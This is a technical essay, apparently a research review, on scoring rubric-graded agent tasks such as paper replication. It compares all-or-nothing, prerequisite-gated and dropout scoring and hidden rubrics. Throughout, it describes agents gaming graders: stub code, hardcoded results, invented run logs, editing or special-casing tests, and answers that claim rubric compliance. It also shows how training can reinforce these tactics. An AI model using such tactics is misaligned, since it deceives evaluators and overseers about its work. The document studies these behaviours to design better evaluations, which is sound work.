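The judge's mistakes can also lower the score of an agent that finishes an experiment. The 50% in the table assumes that the judge never fails correct work. If each correct item independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly failed, an experiment with six correct items passes as a group only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time. The expected score for the agent that finished one experiment is then 37% instead of 50%. Under additive scoring, it would be 47.5%.

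These losses grow quickly with the size of the group. Mehta and colleagues report that on writing and planning tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, the best of 18 models met every criterion 40.4% of the time, and five models did so less than 5% of the time. On simulated office tasks for agents, the best result was 30.8%. They favour giving credit for each criterion in training, because a model can then learn from the difference between meeting 28 of 30 criteria and meeting 15, whereas an all-or-nothing score gives both attempts zero.

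*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar problem when it merged each medical checklist into a single group. Appropriateness was about the same as with ProRubric, but coverage was lower, at 33.5. In about two thirds of the batches of answers compared during training, every answer got the same reward, so those batches provided no basis for preferring one answer over another.

Programming tasks seem to lose less without partial credit. DeepCoder, an open coding model, earned reward in training only when its program passed every sampled test. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for the share of tests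 passed. In its main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning and slightly improved success on the first try, but did worse when the model had many tries. Only 97 training tasks were solved under one reward and not the other. Replicating a paper is much harder than most programming exercises, so an all-or-nothing reward for a whole paper would probably be zero on almost every attempt.

Grouping items by experiment or by claim is a compromise. PaperBench's tree could supply these groups, because Starace and colleagues designed it so that meeting all of a node's children means meeting the node. An evaluator could choose a level of the tree and require every item below each node at that level to pass, without writing new requirements. The right level would depend on how often the judge fails correct work, because even occasional errors would make a branch with hundreds of items almost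 certain to fail.

An evaluator can also use the same verdicts to calculate both the share of tasks on which every item passed and the average share of items passed per task. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents in real research workspaces, reports both scores, using 1,173 checklist items that cover stages from the literature survey to the writing.

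## What changes when credit for one item depends on another?

In an all-or-nothing group, the agent loses credit for both the code and the result if the code is missing or the result is wrong. A prerequisite works in only one direction. Suppose one item requires the submission to train a model for 50 epochs, and another requires the model's accuracy to agree with the paper. If the training never happened, the accuracy came from somewhere else, and the result item should earn nothing even if the number is right. But if the training happened and the accuracy came out wrong, the agent should still get credit for the training.

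The strictest version, called hard gating, gives an item no credit unless all its prerequisites hold. Let m(i) be the judge's verdict on item i, either 1 or 0, and c(i) the credit that finally counts:

c(i) = m(i) · Π c(j)

The product multiplies the final credit for each prerequisite j of item i, not the judge's first verdict on it, so a failure carries through the whole chain. If a result depends on a run and the run depends on some code, missing code removes the credit for all three.

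Prerequisites can deny credit for a hardcoded result that PaperBench's fresh rerun misses. In the "strawberry" example, an agent that types in the answer passes the result item but should fail the items for writing and running the program. If credit for the result item requires passing the other two, the agent gets nothing. The judge can assess the code and the result separately, from different files, because the scoring rule combines the verdicts.

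### The order of items in PaperBench

In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues order the requirements under each node by dependency, so those for a result come after those for the method behind it. But the rubric doesn't record which earlier requirements a later one needs, and the score ignores the order. The only dependency PaperBench enforces is that a submission without reproduce.sh gets no Execution or Result Match credit. Starace and colleagues write that a rubric should ideally specify what each requirement depends on, and suggest dependency graphs as future work.

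Treating the existing order as a set of prerequisites would be too strict. If a paper compares two methods, the code for one has to come after the code for the other in the list, but neither needs the other. Suppose a list has ten items, an agent meets each independently with probability 0.9, and each item counts only if the agent has also met all the earlier ones. The average score falls from 90% to 59%, and much of that loss would come from dependencies that don't exist.

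### How GEAR discounts credit

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer rule for training language models on rubric scores. The paper defines false credit propagation as an item adding to or subtracting from the score when the condition that justifies it is absent. This can happen even if the judge's verdict on each item is correct by itself. For example, an answer may use evidence in the way an item asks, but if the evidence is factually wrong, the item shouldn't earn full credit. Likewise, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

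Their method, GEAR, works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the rubric, but no answers, and labels each item as a core requirement, an extra, a penalty or a condition that determines whether other items apply.
2. These labels limit which pairs of items can be linked. An extra, for example, can't be a prerequisite for a core requirement.
3. For each remaining pair, the model decides whether one item (the child) depends on the other (the parent), and how strongly.
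4. A program removes invalid links and breaks any loops, which leaves a graph with a clear order from parents to children.
5. The judge scores each item from 0 to 1 as usual, and GEAR then reduces the scores of items whose parents are in doubt.

Each link, or edge, has one of three types. The type sets a retention factor λ, the share of its score that a child item keeps if its parent item fails.

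| Type of edge | Meaning | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | The child makes more sense with the parent but can earn credit without it | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | The child should earn little without the parent | 0.2 |
| Activation | The child applies only if the parent holds | 0 |

If p(i) is the judge's score for item i, GEAR calculates the adjusted score q(i) as

q(i) = p(i) · Π [q(j) + (1 − q(j)) · λ(j,i)]

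where the product covers the parents j of item i. An item without parents keeps the judge's score. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose the judge gives a result item a score of 1, but its one strong prerequisite, a training run, scores 0. With a retention factor of 0.2, the result's score is multiplied by 0 + 1 × 0.2 and drops to 0.2. If the result has two strong prerequisites and both score 0, its score drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it has only one and that prerequisite scores 0.5, the result's score drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Setting every retention factor to 1 gives ordinary additive scoring, and setting them all to 0 gives hard gating when the verdicts are all 0 or 1.

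In a long chain, the formula discounts items less the further they are from the failure. Suppose some code fails, a run has that code as its only parent, and a result has that run as its only parent. Both edges are strong, and the judge has wrongly given the run and the result a score of 1. The run keeps 0.2, but the result keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the faked result gets more credit than the faked run. A further item that depends on the result would keep 0.49. A direct edge from the code to the result would cut the result to 0.07. In a replication rubric with many stages, each item would therefore need edges to everything it relies on, not just to the stage before it.

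### Hard gating with a noisy judge

Lv and colleagues trained two small open models by reinforcement learning on medical, writing and legal tasks. They kept everything the same except how the reward combined the item scores. A different and larger judge model then graded the trained models' answers. These are the averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
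|---|---|---|
| Additive | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating used the same graph as GEAR but did worse than using no graph. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating removes valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails one item, the response loses credit for that item and for everything that depends on it, whereas under additive scoring it loses only the credit for that item.

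Suppose an answer meets six items, the last of which depends on the other five, and the judge passes each met item 90% of the time, with independent errors. The last item earns credit 90% of the time under additive scoring but only 53% (0.9⁶) of the time under hard gating. Under GEAR, it keeps 59% of its credit on average if its edges to all five are strong, and 73% if they are weak. In training, a single mistake by the judge on an early item can give two equally good answers very different rewards, so the model learns partly from the judge's errors.

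Measurements of credit lost and kept partly support this explanation. When the judge supported an item but not its parent, GEAR removed 96.5% of the item's unjustified effect on the score, and hard gating removed all of it. When the judge supported both, hard gating kept 19% of the item's score on average and GEAR kept 27%, presumably because other prerequisites had failed. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% of the valid credit and hard gating kept 23%. The estimates of how much valid credit GEAR preserves differ between the two sets of cases, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage comes from preserving that credit.

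Which items the edges connect also matters, since reducing credit arbitrarily didn't help. When Lv and colleagues rewired the graph at random, with the same number of edges of each type, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, compared with 56.7 under additive scoring and 62.9 under GEAR.

Writing each prerequisite into the text of the item that needs it, then scoring additively, gave an average of 70.2 across both models, compared with 66.5 for the original additive reward and 73.3 for GEAR. An evaluator could therefore get about half of GEAR's gain just by editing the rubric. This would probably work less well in PaperBench, because a judge grading a Result Match item doesn't receive the source code and so can't check a condition about it.

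GEAR also beat additive scoring under other judges, leading by 5.4 to 6.3 points with the benchmarks' own grading methods. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But all the tasks asked for text answers, with an average of 4 to 11.5 items each, and no agent wrote files or ran code. The results are therefore good evidence that accounting for dependencies between items can improve a training reward, but weaker evidence about how to grade folders of stubs.

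### DevAI with and without prerequisites

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three development agents that do write and run code. The agents were tested on DevAI, an older benchmark of 55 small AI programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. A graph records which requirements depend on others. A chart of results, for example, depends on loading the data and building the model. The agents all used GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task, so their scores are now out of date.

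Three experts graded every requirement, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Zhuge and colleagues calculated each agent's score twice from these verdicts, once crediting each requirement on its own and once crediting it only if its prerequisites were also met. They did the same with verdicts from language-model judges. One version of the simplest judge had no record of the agents' steps, and another had a hand-collected record.

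| Judge and scoring | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no prerequisites | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Experts, with prerequisites | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Model without step records, no prerequisites | 19.39% | 12.56% | 11.47% |
| Model without step records, with prerequisites | 1.63% | 4.09% | 2.18% |
| Model with step records, no prerequisites | 28.68% | 38.79% | 43.16% |
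| Model with step records, with prerequisites | 17.75% | 33.06% | 32.24% |

When the experts' verdicts were scored with prerequisites, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lost about a third of their credit and MetaGPT lost 70%. The order of the agents didn't change, but the gap between the top two shrank from about 2 points to 0.3, which is roughly one requirement. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed only one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none, so the partial scores, both with and without prerequisites, are more informative about the agents than the completion rate.

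The credit lost to prerequisites doesn't measure farming, because prerequisites would remove credit for a proper chart whether the agent drew it from the output of a badly built model or from placeholder data. The experts had the files and the step records, and they agreed that the agents had met the requirements that lost credit.

The judge without step records was far too strict, and prerequisites made its mistakes lower the scores further. It gave OpenHands about a quarter of the credit that the experts gave when prerequisites were ignored, and less than a thirteenth when they were counted. This is the same problem as in the six-item example, but with a real judge.

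The judge with step records was too lenient towards MetaGPT, and prerequisites didn't correct that. Its score was 1.3 times the experts' score without prerequisites and 2.7 times with them, so it must often have passed both a requirement and its prerequisites. For OpenHands, its score was within 0.3 points of the experts' score without prerequisites but 3.6 points too high with them. It disagreed with the experts on 29% of OpenHands' requirements, but these errors happened to cancel out in the total without prerequisites. Testing a judge only on total scores would therefore not show whether it is accurate enough to use with prerequisites.

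Zhuge and colleagues also built a more capable judge that could search and read the agents' files. A memory of its earlier verdicts, meant to help with later ones, made this judge worse because one wrong verdict could lead to a chain of others, so they left the memory out.

*Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) also records dependencies, but for much longer tasks. It includes 3,278 generated tasks in which an agent has to update linked records, such as the payments, cost entries and summary for a payroll. The median task has 30 criteria. The partial-credit score counts a criterion only if the criteria it depends on also count, as in hard gating. It then averages the criteria within each group, but gives the whole group zero if an essential one fails. In a group of four, failing one ordinary criterion that nothing depends on leaves 75% of the credit, while failing an essential one leaves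 none. The score also excludes any change that was in place before the agent started.

Hao and colleagues don't publish scores with and without these dependencies, so there is no comparison like DevAI's. A dependency removes credit only after the judge has found a failure, and in one of their cases the judge missed one. It passed all 29 criteria of a payroll run, but when the researchers checked the files themselves, they found that the agent had used a tax rate of 19.5% where the rules required 22%.

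### Two rules for the twelve-item example

The direction of the edges makes a large difference in the invented twelve-item example. Each of its two experiments has three code items, two execution items and one result item. The judge wrongly passes a stub with probability 0.5 on a code item, 0.2 on an execution item and 0.1 on a result item.

The obvious rule follows the order of the work. Code items count by themselves, execution items count only if all three code items pass, and the result counts only if the other five items pass. With independent errors, a stub experiment then earns an average of

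3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.1 × 0.2² × 0.5³ = 1.55 items out of 6

or 26%, down from 33% under additive scoring. The rule removes about 90% of the credit for fake runs and results. But three quarters of the stubs' credit came from code items, which are at the start of the chain and have no prerequisites. Replacing the hard gate with GEAR's factor for strong prerequisites would hardly change the score.

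The alternative is to make the code wait for its runs, so that a code item counts only if both execution items for that experiment pass. Execution and result items count by themselves. A stub experiment then earns

3 × 0.5 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.56 items out of 6

or 9%. This rule does much more because it makes the items that are easiest to fake depend on items that are harder to fake. The table assumes that the judge never fails correct work, and that its errors are independent except in the row marked otherwise.

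| Submission | Additive scoring | Runs and results need earlier items | Code needs its runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubs for both experiments | 33% | 26% | 9% |
| The same, if errors coincide as much as possible | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| One experiment finished, the other untouched | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One experiment finished, stubs for the other | 67% | 63% | 55% |
| All code correct, nothing run | 50% | 50% | 0% |

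Requiring an item's prerequisites to pass before giving it credit achieves nothing if the judge's errors coincide. Whenever the judge accepts a false log, it has also accepted the stubs, so every prerequisite of the fake run has already passed. The lenient judge of MetaGPT's work suggests that this is a realistic worry.

If code items earn credit only when the corresponding runs do, an agent that honestly wrote all the code but couldn't run it gets nothing, while an agent that submitted stubs with invented logs gets 9%. That defeats the purpose of having separate Code Development items. The rule also gives agents more reason to invent logs. For an agent with correct code that it hasn't run, faking the runs and results adds an expected 8 points under additive scoring. Under this rule it adds 10 points, or 18 if the same log deceives the judge on both execution items.

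A weak edge doesn't fully solve this. If each failed run leaves a code item with 60% of its credit, stubs score 20% and correct code that never ran scores 18%. The correct code scores higher than the stubs only if that percentage is above about 65%. An evaluator also can't combine the two rules in one graph, because the code would depend on the runs and the runs would depend on the code. With hard gates, requiring both means that the items either all earn credit or all earn none.

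### Who draws the graph, and what a wrong edge costs

People who understand the task are well placed to draw the graph, and expert annotators created DevAI's tasks. But drawing it by hand adds work, and PaperBench's rubrics, with hundreds of items each, already took weeks to write. Lv and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, draw the edges. Two people then checked 180 edges and judged 91.7% valid. The model had chosen the right type for 87.3% of the valid edges. An error in type can matter, since calling a weak prerequisite strong cuts what the child keeps from 0.6 to 0.2.

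That accuracy may not carry over to longer rubrics with more technical items. Even if it did, a rubric of 437 items with about one edge per item, as in the medical benchmark, would contain roughly 35 false edges. The check also didn't measure how many real dependencies the model missed.

If a rubric omits a real dependency between items, the false credit remains, as it would under additive scoring. Adding a dependency that isn't real takes credit from honest work, but only when the parent item is marked as failed. This does little harm if almost every submission meets the parent. It does the most harm when the parent is difficult or easy to misjudge and many items depend on it, because under hard gating they all lose their credit.

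One DevAI task has a questionable dependency. The agent has to write a script that hides text in images, produce images at 1080p resolution, and create images that contain the hidden word "FUTURE". The hidden-word requirement depends on the resolution requirement, although an image's size has little to do with whether it contains the word. An agent that hides the word perfectly in smaller images therefore loses credit for both, and meets one requirement out of three instead of two.

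A list of prerequisites can't express every dependency. Suppose an item requires code that cleans a dataset, and an agent instead downloads a clean copy, which the task allows. The agent misses the cleaning item, but its later results are sound. The right rule would require either the code or the clean copy for the results to earn credit. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR doesn't cover such alternatives, or cases where strength in one item makes up for weakness in another. An agent replicating a paper from scratch often has several legitimate ways to reach a result, so this gap would matter more in PaperBench than in short medical answers.

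Researchers could find many false edges by checking submissions that people have already graded. If graders often find that honest submissions meet the child but not the parent, the edge is probably wrong or should be weak. PaperBench's JudgeEval has item-by-item human verdicts for five papers, so a researcher could draw a graph for those rubrics and test it without running another agent.

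## Does hiding the rubric from the agent make farming harder?

All-or-nothing groups and prerequisites change how much credit a fake can get. An evaluator can also withhold four kinds of information that an agent would use to make a convincing fake, and can hide any of them without hiding the rest.

| Withheld | What becomes harder | What stays easy |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the items | Writing a file to match one item | Submitting a complete-looking repository with a confident README |
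| The weights | Putting fakes where they earn the most | Guessing that the main experiments count for more than minor ones |
| The expected results | Typing in the right number | Typing in a number that fits the paper's claims |
| The existence of partial credit | Knowing that one faked part can earn credit by itself | Assuming that it can, since many graded tasks work that way |

### What PaperBench hides and what it announces

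Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent to prevent overfitting, so the agent has to infer from the paper what to replicate. However, according to the benchmark's general instructions, the agent "may or may not" find a rubric.json file beside the paper, and this file might hold only part of the rubric or a single task. An agent that received the full file would probably also learn each item's type and weight, since the file format stores them next to the item's text.

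PaperBench hides the wording of the rubric items and their exact weights from the agent, but little else. The agent has the paper's results. The instructions describe weighted partial credit and exclude experiments that appear only in an appendix. The sample grading for the "strawberry" example gives one verdict each for the implementation, the execution and the result, so the agent can learn the three item types. In the basic set-up, the system prompt also gives the agent the goal of getting the best possible score.

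An agent can guess much of the wording too, because the rubric's writers derived the items from the paper. One sample item requires code that generates predictions on a named dataset with a named model, as Section 4.1 of the paper describes. An agent that has read Section 4.1 can infer that it should write that code. An honest agent also has to guess the rubric, so an evaluator can't prevent guessing without making the task unfair.

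Coding agents sometimes think about the grader. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues reward hacking in software tasks, lists a behaviour called "evaluator-aware patching", in which the agent reasons about hidden tests or how the benchmark works when choosing its final fix.

A published rubric can also enter a model's training data. Starace and colleagues released their benchmark, and an appendix to their paper prints part of one rubric, including the item about sorting rewards into 32 bins. They discuss a similar risk for the original authors' code, and thought it unlikely to have affected early 2025 models but possible for later ones. Agents can also browse the web during the task. Starace and colleagues say their blacklists cover the original code and other people's replications, but don't mention the rubrics. They keep a held-out set for internal use, which avoids these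 leaks as long as it stays private.

### Fakes that need the rubric and fakes that don't

Hiding the rubric's wording should help most against fakes made for a single item. An agent that could read the rubric might write a stub for each item, repeat the item's wording in the stub's description and name the file after the item. The file name matters because PaperBench's judge ranks the files in a long submission by name. Without the rubric, the agent has to guess which names will rank highly.

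Coding tasks have a close parallel, which *The Verification Horizon* calls visible-test overfitting. In one case, an agent fixing an open-source library shaped its logic around the configuration of a visible test, which it could not have done if the test had been hidden.

An agent can fake a whole replication without knowing any of the rubric's requirements. It can make a folder for every experiment in the paper, add training scripts that do nothing, and write in the README that it has reproduced all the main results. Language models in training have found similarly general tricks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge sometimes gave high scores to answers in which the model claimed to be correct or to comply with the rubric. The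 scores fell when the researchers told a model to regrade the answers without rewarding such claims alone.

Hiding the rubric's wording helps only if it also makes fakes less convincing, because honest agents lose credit too. Suppose an agent can infer 80% of the items from the paper and earns nothing on the others. An honest agent that completes everything it infers drops from 100% to 80%. If the judge passes half of all stubs, a submission made of stubs drops from 50% to 40%. Both lose a fifth of their credit, so faking is as attractive as before. If hiding the wording also lowers a stub's chance of passing from 50% to 30%, the stub submission scores 24%. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

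### AutoExperiment removes the numbers

Hiding the expected results has a more definite effect, because it prevents the agent from copying them. In preliminary versions of the social-science study by Kohler and colleagues, agents often copied results they could see.

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark built around this kind of withholding. It uses 85 functions from the public code of four machine-learning papers, all of which the papers' experiments depend on. In each task, the agent gets a paper, its code with one or more of these functions missing, and the command that runs the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and submit the resulting numbers. To prevent cheating, Kim and colleagues removed all numerical results from each paper's text.

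Removing the results from the paper serves the same purpose in AutoExperiment as the fresh rerun does in PaperBench. AutoExperiment doesn't rerun the agent's code. It only compares the submitted numbers with those from the original code, and the agent passes if every number is within 5%. If the paper still contained the results, an agent could copy them and skip the experiment. With the results removed, an agent that skipped the experiment would have to guess them, and a task with one missing function has about six on average. If each guess independently had a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, all six would be right one time in a million.

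A model might instead remember the published numbers from its training. AutoExperiment partly guards against this because Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments to save time, for example by cutting the number of training steps. The correct answer is then whatever the original code produces in the shortened run. One sample task trains an image classifier for a single pass through ten images, a result the original paper wouldn't report. Other evaluators could deliberately change a setting so that the correct answer is one nobody has published.

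A paper with blank tables may still state that its method beats the old one, and an agent can invent numbers to match. AutoExperiment's 5% margin would catch them, but PaperBench grades on general trends, so blanking the tables would help it less. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes Replica, a set of tasks that removes one results figure from each paper, though the remaining text may still describe the figure's trend. Replica's judge also gets the original figure, the agent's code and a record of everything the agent did, and can rerun the code.

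Kim and colleagues also tested agents that couldn't read the paper. With one function missing, an agent running GPT-4o passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it, because it could often infer the function from the rest of the code. With four functions missing, the agent without the paper failed every task. Hiding a rubric that follows its paper closely should have little effect, as in the one-function case, because the agent can infer much of the rubric from the paper.

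### Comparing agents with and without the criteria

The closest controlled comparison comes from coding tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared three levels of access to the tests:

- With full access, agents could read and edit them.
- With read-only access, agents could read them but not change them.
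- With hidden tests, agents could do neither.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. It didn't stop other methods, such as writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases. The researchers recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only.

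The fall to near zero is partly a product of the design. An agent can pass the contradictory test only by giving a wrong answer, which it is unlikely to do by accident if it can't see the test. Rubric items cover work that the paper describes, so an agent can fake that work without seeing the rubric. A confidently written README may also sway a judge, but it has no effect on a test that a program runs. Hiding a rubric is therefore likely to reduce gaming much less than hiding these tests did.

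No similar comparison seems to have been published for long agent tasks graded by a rubric. PaperBench would be a convenient place to run one, because its instructions already allow for a partial rubric. A researcher could do it like this:

1. Choose half of the branches in each rubric at random and show the agent only those. Splitting by branch matters, because an agent that sees half the items in a branch can guess the other half.
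2. Run the agent and grade the whole rubric as usual.
3. Have experts check a sample of the passed items from the shown and hidden branches, and count those for which the agent hadn't done the work.
4. Run the same agent on the same papers with no rubric, to see how much the shown half changes the total score.

Comparing shown and hidden items within one submission controls for the paper's difficulty and the agent's skill. The check in step 3 is essential because honest agents will also do better on the items they can see. Similarly, a program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply be wrong, so *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in programming tasks, counts it as a hack only if it copies values from the tests or returns hardcoded answers. The study also counts hacks as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests, since a program that failed them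 gained nothing. The equivalent here is the share of passed items that the agent farmed.

At 2025 prices, a 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 and grading it cost $66, so three runs on each of 20 papers would cost about $28,000. If experts checked 400 passed items that the agent had been shown and 400 that had been hidden from it, and found that it had farmed 10% of the shown items and 5% of the hidden ones, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors. That assumes the items are independent, but items from the same run aren't, so the real experiment would need a larger sample.

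### Learning items without reading them

If the reward in training comes from a rubric, a model can learn what the items demand even when the rubric isn't in the prompt. It tries different things and is rewarded for some of them.

A public training set includes a medical question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Its rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A model that sees only the question has no reason to use that title. But if one of its attempts happens to include the section, that attempt scores higher, and training makes similar answers more likely. Requirements that recur across many questions, such as clear organization, are much easier to learn this way because each of those questions reinforces them.

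Replica's developers hid the rubrics from the agent during training to discourage gaming. Each task has its own rubric, but all of them cover the same five subjects: how well the figure matches, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with integrity. The agent could therefore still learn what usually earns credit. The developers report that their trained agent was less inclined to hardcode outputs than leading commercial models, but they didn't train a second agent with the rubrics visible, so hiding them may have had nothing to do with the difference.

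### Dropping items at random during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a way to make fixed items harder to exploit. At each training step, they remove a random part of the rubric before calculating the reward:

R = Σ m(i) · w(i) · s(i) / Σ m(i) · w(i)

Here s(i) is 1 if the judge passes item i and 0 otherwise, w(i) is the item's weight, and m(i) is 1 if the item counts at this step and 0 otherwise. At least three items always count. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The same reduced rubric applies to all 16, because the comparison would otherwise be unfair.

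If each item drops out with probability f, an answer's lead over the group has, before rescaling,

mean = (1 − f) · Σ w(i) · d(i)

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w(i)² · d(i)²

where d(i) is the answer's verdict on item i minus the group's average verdict. Suppose half the group passes each item. One answer leads by passing a single item worth 10 points, and another leads by passing ten items worth 1 point each. Both lead by 5 points on the full rubric and by 2.5 on average when f is 0.5. But the first answer's lead is either 5 or 0, depending on one item, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.8. Dropout thus makes the reward less dependable for an answer that relies on one item. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method, not as a proven explanation.

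They trained open models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with rubrics averaging nearly 30 items. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks. When the largest model trained on medical questions without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

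| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these runs, but most settings were run only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the items dropped, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second, no better than training without dropout. If two runs with the same settings can differ by 3.1 points, the medical gains could all be chance, though the science gains are larger and harder to explain that way.

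Yang and colleagues conclude that dropping 30% to 50% of the rubric items works best. Of the five rates they tested on the largest model with medical questions, only 60% did worse than dropping nothing (27.7 against 28.2). They suggest that too few items remained to cover everything that makes an answer good. But dropping 20% did slightly better than dropping 40%, so the best range is uncertain.

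Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three items repeat a requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similarly worded items together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs just described, and averaging both runs of each method cuts it to about 0.9.

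Dropout didn't prevent the models from learning what the rubrics reward. Late in training, the weaker judge gave the largest model 97.6% on the full medical training rubrics, compared with 98.0% without dropout. The model had seen each question only once or twice by then, so it had probably learned what such rubrics usually require and what the judge accepts, rather than the items for each question. At step 600, with half the items dropped, the stronger judge rejected items that the weaker judge had passed in 37.9% of medical cases and 34.7% of science cases, down from 41.5% and 43.4% without dropout.

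The method also leaves a badly written item in place. *RubricArmor* (2026), which describes a way to repair rubrics before training, notes that all such changes to the training process have this limitation. An empty function that satisfies an item earns credit at every step in which the item counts.

All of these experiments used written answers, not agents with files and code. Dropout also wouldn't help in a single evaluation, because grading a random half of equally weighted items doesn't change a stub submission's expected score. Keeping some criteria out of training altogether is more useful for evaluation, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the damage from training appeared only on criteria the reward had never included.

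### What honest agents lose

An honest agent can leave out required work because nobody told it the work was required. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, since they had to choose what matters and how much. An agent may replicate a paper well and still lose credit for making different choices, such as plotting its F1 scores without saving them when an item requires a record of the scores. PaperBench's addendum reduces this problem, partly by listing what is out of scope, but a separate addendum contains reference information that only the judge gets.

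Hiding the expected results from an agent removes one way for it to catch mistakes. A researcher who gets 40% accuracy where the paper reports 90% knows that something is wrong and looks for the bug. An agent without the paper's number may submit the 40% in good faith.

Hiding partial credit from the agent could even encourage faking. An agent that knows it can earn credit for half a replication has a reason to stop there and report it honestly. An agent that believes only a complete replication counts expects no credit for half, so it has more to gain from faking the rest.

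An evaluator could show the agent the upper levels of the rubric tree, which list the experiments to replicate and their weights, and hide the detailed items. The agent would then know what to work on and how to divide its time. A dishonest agent could also see where credit is concentrated, but it could have guessed most of that from the paper. The evaluator should also state any requirement that the agent couldn't infer, such as a file format or a list of metrics to record.

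## What does training on such scores teach a model?

When a judge wrongly passes an item in an evaluation, one score is too high. If developers use that score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model also becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to get the pass.

### How a false pass becomes a habit

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets an advantage:

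A(j) = (R(j) − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

R(j) is the reward for attempt j, the mean and standard deviation are over all rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a stub in a high-scoring submission along with the honest work around it.

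In the invented twelve-item example, suppose two attempts each finish the first experiment and earn 6 items. The honest attempt also gets one piece of code working for the second experiment and scores 7. The other fills the second experiment with stubs, and the judge wrongly passes two of them, so it scores 8. The advantages are −0.71 for the honest attempt and +0.71 for the one with stubs. With correct verdicts, the scores would be 7 and 6, and the signs would be reversed.

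Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a small lead can count as much as a large one. In a group of two, the advantages are ±0.71 whether the attempts differ by one rubric item or by six.

How often the stubs outscore the honest attempt depends on what that attempt achieves in the second experiment. The table uses the same assumed false-pass chances as before, with independent errors.

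| Items honestly earned in the second experiment | Stubs score higher | Scores are equal | Stubs score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 69% |

In the first row, submitting stubs can't lower the score, because additive scoring gives a rejected stub the same credit as an empty file. Once the model can write all three pieces of code, training usually favours honest work. The pressure to fake is therefore strongest on the parts of a task that the model can't yet do, which are the parts that developers most want it to learn.

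A rare behaviour can spread this way. If 2% of attempts contain stubs, 28% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one with stubs. If each update multiplied the odds of using stubs by 1.1, the rate would rise from 2% to 50% in about 41 updates. By then most groups would contain several attempts with stubs, and training would favour the stubs that best fooled the judge.

### Credit for missing content

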